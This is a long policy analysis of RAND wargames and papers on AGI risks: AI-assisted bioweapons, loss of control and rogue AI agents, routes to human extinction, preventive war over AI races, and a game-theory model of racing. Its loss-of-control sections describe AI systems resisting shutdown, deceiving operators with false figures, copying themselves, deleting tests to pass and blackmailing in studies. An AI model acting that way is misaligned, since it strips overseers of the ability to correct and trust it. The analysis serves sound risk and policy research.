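RAND's Viral Uplift exercise explored what the government would do if these defenses failed. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

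The participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, meaning systems that would detect an unusual disease before it spread widely. They also wanted to monitor who was acquiring these weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence.

Their advice depended on several questions they could not settle, including whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If it only speeds up what existing weapons programs do, the government could respond mainly by expanding the intelligence and public health work it already does. If it lets people attack who could not have done so before, agencies that watch known programs may miss them.

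Participants also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions on models apply even to attackers nobody has identified, but they inconvenience every legitimate user. Targeting particular groups avoids that problem but requires knowing who the attackers are, which is hardest with the lone beginners whom a malicious mentor would help. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a short summary of the exercise, reports that participants saw a need for both approaches and doubted that anyone could contain the technology for long.

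A third dispute concerned deterrence, specifically what an adversary would have to do before the United States retaliated or escalated. The accident in the scenario makes this harder to settle, because a government that promises to punish a biological attack has to decide whether the promise covers a leak, possibly before it knows whether the release was accidental.

The scenario is less informative about Mitre's original worry because it combines an accident with an arms race that includes states. The players spent their time on a crisis in which a lone amateur would be only one of many dangers.

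### Why this problem pulls against the others

The participants' last disagreement, over how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security, also applies outside biology. Controls on access make it harder for a nonexpert to use a model as a mentor, but they also slow adoption, which may determine whether a country gains or loses power from AGI. For example, a model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses is less helpful to a cult, but also to a vaccine company.

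Guerra favors tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists, but not the public, use the riskiest data. She is most concerned about open tools and data from universities, since drug companies already keep much of theirs private. Tiered access would reduce the conflict between safety and adoption, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. A small company or a researcher in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a famous university. Tiered access would also do little to stop a trusted insider, such as the Army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks, or a user like those in Anthropic's five cases, if that user had a real post at a recognized institution.

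The early warning that participants ranked first avoids much of this trade-off. It works the same way whether a virus comes from nature, an accident or an attack, and it does not require restricting a model. It also gives rivals little cause for alarm, unlike research on dangerous pathogens, which another government could mistake for a weapons program. But it helps only after people are infected, so it cannot replace efforts to prevent an attack.

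Restrictions on models also work only if no comparable model is freely available. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models that gave Brent and McKelvey accurate guidance. If an American company restricts access to its best biological model and a developer elsewhere publishes one nearly as good, the United States accepts the drawbacks of the restriction and gets little protection. For this reason, and because a pandemic would reach both countries, the United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from third parties, even while they compete in other areas.

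## Loss of control: AI systems as independent actors

Mitre and Predd's fourth problem is an AGI with enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent actor in world affairs, which they call an artificial entity with agency. Unlike a malicious mentor, such an AGI could do harm without anyone seeking its help. In his written testimony, Mitre gave the example of an AGI that programs well enough to "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace.

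Agency here describes how a system behaves, so it does not require consciousness or feelings. A thermostat has almost none, because its maker fixed its one response in advance. A system has much more if it chooses its own steps toward a goal and finds another way when blocked. It is a matter of judgment where on this scale a tool becomes an independent actor. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that agency is the source of behavior such as deception and resistance to shutdown, but that researchers lack the means to measure or control it.

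### Four problems under one name

Under this heading, Mitre and Predd group four problems that need different remedies: dependence on machines, misalignment, systems beyond their operators' reach, and full loss of control.

Dependence means people rely on machine decisions they no longer understand. This can happen even when the machine does exactly what its designers intended and has a working off switch. Suppose a power company lets an AI balance its grid for ten years, and the engineers who used to do the job retire. The company can still turn the AI off, but the city would lose power.

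RAND philosopher Benjamin Boudreaux warns in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency to AI. The change could feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier. One of the three mechanisms he describes is disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) advises governments and organizations to track how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. For example, a bank might have five people who approve loans by majority vote and replace them with AI systems one at a time. Each replacement looks like a small saving, but after the third, the AI systems hold a majority.

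Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to check whether they could put people back in charge, which requires keeping staff who still know how to do the work. This is sensible but expensive, and a bank that does it may lose business to one that does not.

A misaligned system pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended, but it may still be fully under control. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, but the programmer can restore them and stop using the assistant.

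A system can also be beyond its developer's control without being misaligned. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who run copies on their own computers can switch those copies off, but the developer no longer can, even if the copies behave well.

In a full loss of control, a system pursues its own objectives and nobody can correct it or shut it down. Mitre explained that such a system might resist being turned off because almost any objective is harder to achieve after a shutdown. An AI built to maximize a company's sales, for example, would have a reason to avoid a shutdown even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. It would also need the means to avoid one, such as the ability to copy itself to other computers or to mislead the people watching it.

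Other papers define loss of control differently. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines a loss-of-control event as any incident, minor or catastrophic, in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They point out that a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess the threat, so the definition affects what companies have to do.

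### Proxies and owners who look away

A state's use of AI as a deniable proxy is harder to classify. A government might release an AI agent with orders to damage a rival's power grid, then cut all contact so that nobody can trace the attack. The operators have deliberately put the agent beyond their reach, but it is still doing what they wanted. Under Vermeer's definition this is not a loss of control, though it may look exactly like one to the engineers defending the grid.

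How the victim should respond depends on whether the attackers secretly kept an off switch. If they did, threatening their government might end the attack. If they did not, carrying out the threat could punish them but could not stop the agent.

The agent might also go beyond its orders. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine, and it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. An AI proxy that spread in the same way would be both an act of state and a loss of control.

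If a company's trading agent breaks the law and the company keeps it running for the profits, people have control and are misusing it. But if the agent has reassured its managers with false figures, they can still shut it down but don't know they have reason to. An AI can therefore resist shutdown by deceiving people, even if it never interferes with the shutdown mechanism.

### Whether AI could cause human extinction

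The worst possible result of losing control of AI is human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) studies that possibility. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that they set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute that hypothesis.

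Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. They counted only outcomes in which no one survived. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The researchers examined three routes to extinction and reached a different verdict on each.

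RAND researchers considered three ways AI could contribute to nuclear war: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorized control of the weapons. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if every nuclear weapon exploded, some people would probably survive.

RAND researchers could not rule out that an AI could cause human extinction with an engineered disease, and they could not say whether this was likely. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors.

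Deliberately speeding up ordinary climate change would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but releasing far more potent greenhouse gases could in principle do so. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

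Vermeer and his co-authors also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing. It would have to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human maintainers. The last is hard to meet today because power stations and data centers stop working without people, but capable robots would make it easier. A September 2025 RAND paper on robotics warns that robots controlled by AGI could proliferate, though its authors expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many contexts.

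The team concluded that extinction by these three routes is not plausible unless somebody or something intends it, and that even then the obstacles are considerable. But the finding about intent applies only to the routes the team studied. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing forests for farms, and an AI pursuing some other goal on a large enough scale might do the same to people.

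The team mainly considered one route at a time, although it acknowledged that an attacker might combine them and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. An AI much more capable than the team might also find a method the team did not think of. This objection is fair but hard to use in analysis, because assuming that an AI can do anything leads back to Fearon's "Calvinball", in which every defense fails by definition.

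The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization, makes a better objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. As an example, it cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or roughly 0.01 percent.

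The example shows how few deaths can force a surrender, but Germany also had an army in the Netherlands to enforce it. An AI would need an equivalent, such as robots or human followers, and would need it almost everywhere. Otherwise, countries that had not surrendered could help free the others, as they did the Netherlands in 1945. Still, the Observatory is right that the RAND team set the bar very high. Most governments would consider a permanent loss of control a catastrophe even without extinction, and the report does not estimate how hard that would be to cause.

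Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they care a great deal. His argument works against giving up AI forever but is weaker against a delay, because a delay only postpones the benefits. He instead proposes measures that would be useful whatever the risk from AI: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

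### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected of the attack. The exercise did not test the right-hand column of the table below, which is inferred from the players' reasoning.

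| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | What could go wrong if they were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States threatens a country whose help it may need |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | The coalition may include the attacker |
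| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | China, if responsible, learns how the United States defends itself |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. They therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an attack by AI agents quickly, identify the agents' owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. AI companies have much of the expertise needed for this, so some players proposed an arrangement for calling on it at short notice.

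Investigators who traced an attack to a model might learn which company trained it but not who had modified it or given it orders. The most useful result of the first turn may therefore be the steps that made sense whoever was responsible. Players suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military command, isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

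Fear of another attack made players more aggressive and more willing to accept disruption at home. They wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before it was compromised, but did not know which systems to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers too much of the economy to give much guidance. They were also unsure how a shutdown would affect the public, including people who depend on automated water supplies.

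Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over a network. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to agree to install them. Players in two of the runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. Whoever controlled the switches would have power over a great deal of private property, and a hacker who gained access to the switches could cause the disruption they were meant to prevent.

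In every run, once the players learned that rogue AI agents were behind the attack, they wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer later assessed the available technical means of countering a rogue AI worldwide and concluded that they were unlikely to be reliable or effective.

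The agents never communicated, so players had to guess the agents' goals. Players asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology. This would be valuable because a threat works only if it endangers one of the AI's goals. An AI's motives are also easy to misread. An agent that seizes factories may be preparing for war, or it may be following a badly written instruction to increase production.

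Players in all four runs wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care. In one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government would need a separate, secure way to communicate. At least some players in each run also wanted to continue AI research during the attack, because they thought only AI could defend against AI attacks. That might be true, but it would mean giving new AI systems access to critical networks when people had the most reason to distrust AI.

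Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a form of civil defense. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Players agreed more about other countries. In all four runs, they considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought it would help to have a back channel to Beijing before a crisis. Both think-tank analysts and officials held this view, and all 11 players in the last run were current or former officials. A rogue AI would threaten both the United States and China, and the formal model by Abraham and colleagues treats such a catastrophe as a cost, *c*, that both sides bear. But players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency.

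A back channel would help only if each side believed the other's account of the attack. The scenario avoids this difficulty by confirming in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, American officials might be only 70 percent sure, and Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans had invented the rogue AI to hide their own operation. Exchanging technical evidence in advance and agreeing on what would count as proof might help more than a back channel.

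In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also recommend some steps to take before a crisis, including better protection for model weights and algorithms, stronger safety cultures, and systems that are secure by design. AI developers would be responsible for most of this work, whereas the players in the tabletop exercise represented the government.

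### Signs observed so far

Researchers have already seen some of the behavior that a loss of control would involve. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* cites studies in which models deceived people, resorted to blackmail, protected their goals and resisted attempts to shut them down. It describes this behavior as an ordinary result of current training methods and says the risks grow as models become more capable. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* listed deceiving human operators among the warning signs already observed.

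These findings fall far short of the events in Robot Insurgency's second turn. They bear mainly on one of Vermeer's four requirements for extinction, the ability to persuade or deceive people. A model that misleads its operators in a study may be unable to keep up the deception for months, and it still needs people to maintain the computers it runs on. But Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

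### Who answers for an AI's actions

Calling AI an actor can draw attention away from the people responsible. Mitre and Predd's phrase "independent actor on the global stage" can have this effect, even though they do not propose legal personhood for AI. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, a headline might say that an AI had attacked the hospital, when it could equally say that a company had connected an untested agent to the hospital's network.

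The objection is right about blame, but the concept is still useful. When a dangerous dog gets loose, the people trying to catch it have to predict what it will do next, and its owner is still liable for any bite. Officials facing a rogue AI would also have to predict its behavior, and they could do so without excusing the company that built it.

An AI system may have no single owner. One company might publish a model, an unknown user might remove its safeguards, and a third party might unknowingly rent out the computers the model runs on. Governments could reduce this difficulty by deciding beforehand which of these parties must keep records, maintain a means of shutdown and pay for damage.

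There is also a security reason to hold states responsible for the AI agents they release, whether or not they can still control them. If governments accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, any state that wants to attack a rival has a reason to use an AI agent and claim that it escaped. Holding states responsible would remove much of that incentive, but it would still depend on finding out which state had released the agent, the question that players in Robot Insurgency most wanted to answer.

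## Instability: the danger of the race itself

Mitre and Predd's fifth problem, instability, is that uncertainty about AGI could start a war before anyone has built it. Mitre told the Senate that governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and about what its first owner would gain, could matter as much as the technology. He warned that a quest for superiority could cause the conflict it was meant to deter. Uncertainty could also start a war after an attack by a rogue AI, if it were unclear who had released it.

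This could happen even if AGI is impossible. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

### From a belief to an attack

The race becomes dangerous when leaders believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If they expect a modest lead that rivals can close in a few years, they have little reason to risk a war over it.

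They also struggle to see how much progress the rival has made. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but Kreps points out that much of AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. Brundage is slightly more hopeful, because outsiders can roughly estimate a country's computing power. But a company can use a data center in another country, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better training methods get more out of each chip. A rival laboratory that publishes nothing for six months may have failed or may be hiding a breakthrough.

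Leaders may feel they have to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project before they know enough about it. The project is easiest to attack while it is unfinished, because a rival with AGI might defend its data centers far better or retaliate with new weapons. Waiting would give spies time to learn more, but by then an attack might no longer work.

These beliefs combine into a rough rule that an attack looks worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, *q* is the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* is the harm that the rival's advantage would do, and *C* is the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation.

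Suppose that *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *q* is 50 percent. Leaders would then attack if they estimated that *p* was above 40 percent, whether or not they were right.

The same rule shows how Mueller's three ways of averting an attack could work. If the rival spreads out its data centers and *q* falls to 25 percent, leaders would attack only if they put *p* above 80 percent. If a threat of retaliation raises *C* to 60, they would not attack even if they were certain of the danger. A believable offer to share AGI's benefits might lower *L* to 30, in which case they would not attack either.

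These numbers are invented, and real leaders would have to guess. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine military faculty reposted, this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

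A government would lose less from covert sabotage than from war, so leaders might try it on much weaker evidence. If *C* were only 2 in the first example, sabotage would look worthwhile once *p* passed 4 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance, a proposal they call mutual assured AI malfunction. But training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government already expecting sabotage might blame a rival for a fault in its own software.

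### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. In the version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they analyze three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from getting one.

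The country that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that might not work. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to help win the war and limit the retaliation.

The American nuclear monopoly shows how a lead can tempt a country to attack a rival before it catches up. Some prominent Americans, reportedly including the mathematician and RAND adviser John von Neumann, favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected the idea. If Burdette and Demelash are right, reaching AGI first would not end the danger for the United States, because American leaders would face the same temptation.

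Some American analysts already discuss attacking China to prevent it from taking the lead. In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Stokes writes that if a surprise breakthrough puts China close to reaching AGI first, the US government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on Chinese data centers before China reaches AGI. The report is not government policy, but Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them a reason to hide their data centers.

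Data centers have also become targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the strikes show that states will attack data centers during a war, but not that they would start a war to attack them.

Players in games have been more willing to attack than Burdette and Demelash's estimate suggests. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game academics have developed since 2019, in which players lead governments and AI companies. Players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying "radically transformative AI". This shows that the reasoning for an attack comes naturally to people in that position. The game is weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack, because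 players lose nothing if they start a war.

Mazarr argues that the belief that would drive a preventive attack is mostly absent for now. American officials and AI leaders think they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to act. He accepts that this could change if one clear threshold appeared. A government could also see a threshold where none exists, for example if it believed a company's claim to have built AGI.

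In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark discusses Burdette and Demelash's work and asks whether it is wise to persuade policymakers that powerful AI is coming if that belief makes war more likely. The alternative, he writes, is to say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. But officials will hear about AGI anyway, often from companies seeking government money. It would be safer to brief them on both the reasons to expect AGI and the reasons to doubt that it would give anyone a decisive advantage.

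### Kreps's case for moving faster

Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks a faster race could make conflict less likely. Writing in 2025, she expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. She sees AGI's arrival as less dangerous than the long wait before it, when governments know that something transformative is coming but not when or who will control it.

She starts from the premise that uncertainty does more than power or speed to bring states into conflict. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The Cuban crisis supports this premise only in part. Uncertainty made the crisis more dangerous, because Washington did not know that Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons. But it began with accurate information about a new threat, when an American spy plane photographed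 Soviet missiles there.

Fearon showed in a 1995 article that a state may start a preventive war because a rival that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. The state about to fall behind might prefer to fight now even if both governments agreed, with no uncertainty, on which of them would pull ahead and when.

Kreps next assumes that uncertainty is worst before AGI arrives. Private companies lead the research, and their decisions may send signals that no government intended. She is probably right that this period is confusing, but the confusion might continue after AGI arrives. Governments could disagree about whether a particular system was AGI. Even if they agreed, they would not know whether its owner could turn it into a weapon.

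She then argues that moving quickly would shorten the dangerous period. Speed helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. If a slow race lasts 20 years with a 1 percent chance of war each year, the total chance of war is about 18 percent. A five-year race with the same yearly risk cuts the total to about 5 percent, but if the faster race raises the yearly risk to 5 percent, the total is about 23 percent. In this example, the faster race is safer only if its yearly risk stays below about 4 percent.

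Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders understand one another. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, trace a blockade's effects on domestic politics, or warn that a proxy conflict might spread. Rival governments could build separate systems but test them with shared methods, so that their forecasts started from similar assumptions. Kreps thinks the uniformity that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be useful here, because leaders who receive similar forecasts are less likely to misread each other.

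Fearon's doubts that AGI could forecast a war apply to such systems too, and leaders might distrust a reassuring forecast from a rival's system. Kreps accepts that AGI could repeat its users' mistakes or make up information, and she wants militaries to start testing for such failures early. This testing would be useful even if AGI never became a good forecaster.

Finally, Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which major governments and competing companies can follow one another's test results or the scale of their training runs. She acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. She proposes small steps that others can verify, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centers' energy use.

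Her conclusion depends most on this last assumption. A fast, secret race would give governments less time to learn about each other and more reason to fear a surprise. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs helped correct this mistake by showing that the United States was ahead, which building missiles faster would not have done. Governments may likewise be able to get the benefits of transparency about AGI without speeding up.

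### Brundage's case against unbridled competition

Brundage thinks competition destroys the conditions that Kreps relies on. His evidence comes mainly from AI companies. By 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back new models for many months, but by 2025 they described outside testing that lasted days or weeks.

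He concedes that companies had become better at testing, which explains some of the change. But if better testing explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known flaws before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that widely available coding systems cheated on programming problems.

Brundage expects governments to behave similarly. A military that takes time to test an AI system may fear losing ground to one that does not, so militaries will automate more of warfare. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that they do great damage before people can intervene.

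He takes the idea from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges later canceled some of the trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. Militaries could build similar pauses into their systems, but nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. People have sometimes paused to question a warning themselves, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false, but a flash war might leave no time for such a judgment.

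Brundage also thinks a deliberate attack on a country that seems close to a breakthrough is more likely than it was in the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, hold military talks and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, or leaders could believe that it had. Fearon partly agrees, and thinks it plausible that a shorter timeline would be more destabilizing because it would increase the risk of panic.

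Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI is also less reassuring about the transition to AGI. If a state thought AGI was about to make its missiles useless, it might restore its deterrent by smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Even if this preserved deterrence, an accident or a false alarm could destroy a city.

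Brundage's case is weakest where he extends it from companies to armies. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days of releasing it, but officers who deploy an unreliable weapon may get their own troops killed, so they have stronger reasons to test it. Brundage's remedy of shared standards, inspections and incentives is also risky, because in extreme cases it includes the threat of force against countries that break the rules. He argues that this differs from a preventive attack because the target would have violated a clear standard, but the target might not see the difference.

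### What would decide between them

Brundage and Kreps disagree partly about dates. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right, little of the dangerous period is left to shorten, so the case for speeding up is weak even by Kreps's reasoning. Progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's.

Mitre, Horowitz and the other editors of the collection write that the answer probably depends on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competition, and on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Researchers could measure some of this by recording how long companies test each model, how much they disclose about its training, and how many of the flaws found after release were already known. If companies disclosed more and tested better when competition was fiercest, that would support Kreps. Brundage's examples suggest that testing gets worse under competition,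 but they come from a few companies over about two years.

Researchers could test Kreps's claim about shared forecasts now by giving American and Chinese analysts the same description of a crisis, asking each group what the other side would do, and then letting both use the same AI system. Kreps would have some evidence for the stabilizing effect she expects if their predictions moved closer together and became more accurate, but not if each group trusted the system only when it agreed with them.

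The most useful thing to know about flash wars would be how much time commanders have to overrule an automated response. That time could shrink even if progress toward AGI slowed, because militaries can automate decisions with the AI they already have.

Brundage has the stronger case on present evidence. Kreps gives good reasons for governments to be open about their progress, but weaker reasons for them to hurry.

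### The Two Moonshots exercise

The Two Moonshots exercise by Predd, Chessen and Smith puts players in such a race. China has a $200 billion program, and an American company claims to have reached AGI. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China intends to succeed within 12 months. In the second, the company asks for direct government support.

Both turns require players to judge a technical claim from someone with a reason to exaggerate. Chinese officials might promise AGI in 12 months to win funding, and an American company asking for help has an interest in claiming success. Players therefore wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad well enough to check such claims. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies, which could allow closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

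To speed up American development, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. This could help a company train better models, but it would also make it a more valuable target for Chinese spies.

The players disagreed about how a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. They wanted the government to have a quick way to find out whether AGI gave its first owner a durable advantage. Their views on that question affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This is the first step on the path to an attack, and it appeared in the discussion even though nobody in the scenario had used AGI as a weapon.

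They also disagreed about which danger to put first. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or accelerate America's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Abraham and colleagues build a similar trade-off into their mathematical model of the race.

Girven lists the ability to act quickly among the common themes of the six runs. Speed would help if a breakthrough were real, but it would leave less time for the technical checks that players wanted, which are the main protection against acting on a false claim. A government could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance which steps need no proof, such as improving a laboratory's security, and which should wait for independent tests, such as any action against Chinese facilities.

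Six runs cannot show how often real officials would choose each course. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks warns that most of the supposedly analytic wargames it reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately account for bias, partly because players' backgrounds affect the results in ways that are hard to measure. For example, a session full of China specialists might recommend different steps from one full of AI safety researchers, even in the same scenario. RAND could learn more by giving similar groups different intelligence about the value of being first and comparing how many players recommended confronting China.

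The exercise also covers only the American side of the race. Players might see giving a laboratory money and classified data as a sensible response to China's program. Chinese leaders could see the same steps as proof that the United States had achieved AGI and was preparing to use it. Adding a second team to play the Chinese leadership, with only partial information about the Americans' decisions, would show whether each side's precautions alarmed the other.

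## A game-theory model of racing and restraint

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about whether AI itself or falling behind China was the greater danger. Abraham and colleagues modeled this disagreement mathematically to find out when two countries that would both be better off going slowly race anyway, and when they could hold back.

They start from the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named.

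### The choices and the payoffs

Each of two countries chooses how fast to develop AGI without knowing what the other has chosen. The options are "baseline" development, which leaves room for reducing risks, and "accelerated" development, which gives up some risk reduction for speed. Exactly one country then reaches AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, the value of both inventing and using the technology. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI later.

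If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50 percent. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, a loss of control or a war between great powers. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity, so a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1,000 counts as 10.

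Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. These numbers are invented, as are the others used below. If both countries choose baseline, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. If one accelerates alone, it has a 70 percent chance of being first and expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, minus the cost. The slower country expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20, or 44, minus the same cost. If both accelerate, their chances are even again and each expects 60 minus the cost.

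Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by 16, before subtracting the cost. It adds 0.5 − *x* to the country's chance of being first, here 20 percentage points, and being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, here 80. In general, this racing gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Which game the countries are in depends on whether the racing gain is larger than *c*.

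| | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival stays at the baseline, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival also accelerates. Each country therefore accelerates whatever it expects from the other, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. A mutual promise to go slowly would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

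When the cost is 30, the two countries are in a coordination game. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 60 by holding back too and only 46 by accelerating, so if each expects the other to hold back, both do. But if each expects the other to race, both race and get 30. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Why a racing rival is always worth racing

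A higher cost removes the incentive to race against a cautious rival, but not against one that is already racing. In both columns of the table, a country whose rival accelerates gains 16 by accelerating too (50 instead of 34, or 30 instead of 14). This gain is the same whatever the value of *c*, because the rival has already imposed the cost on both countries.

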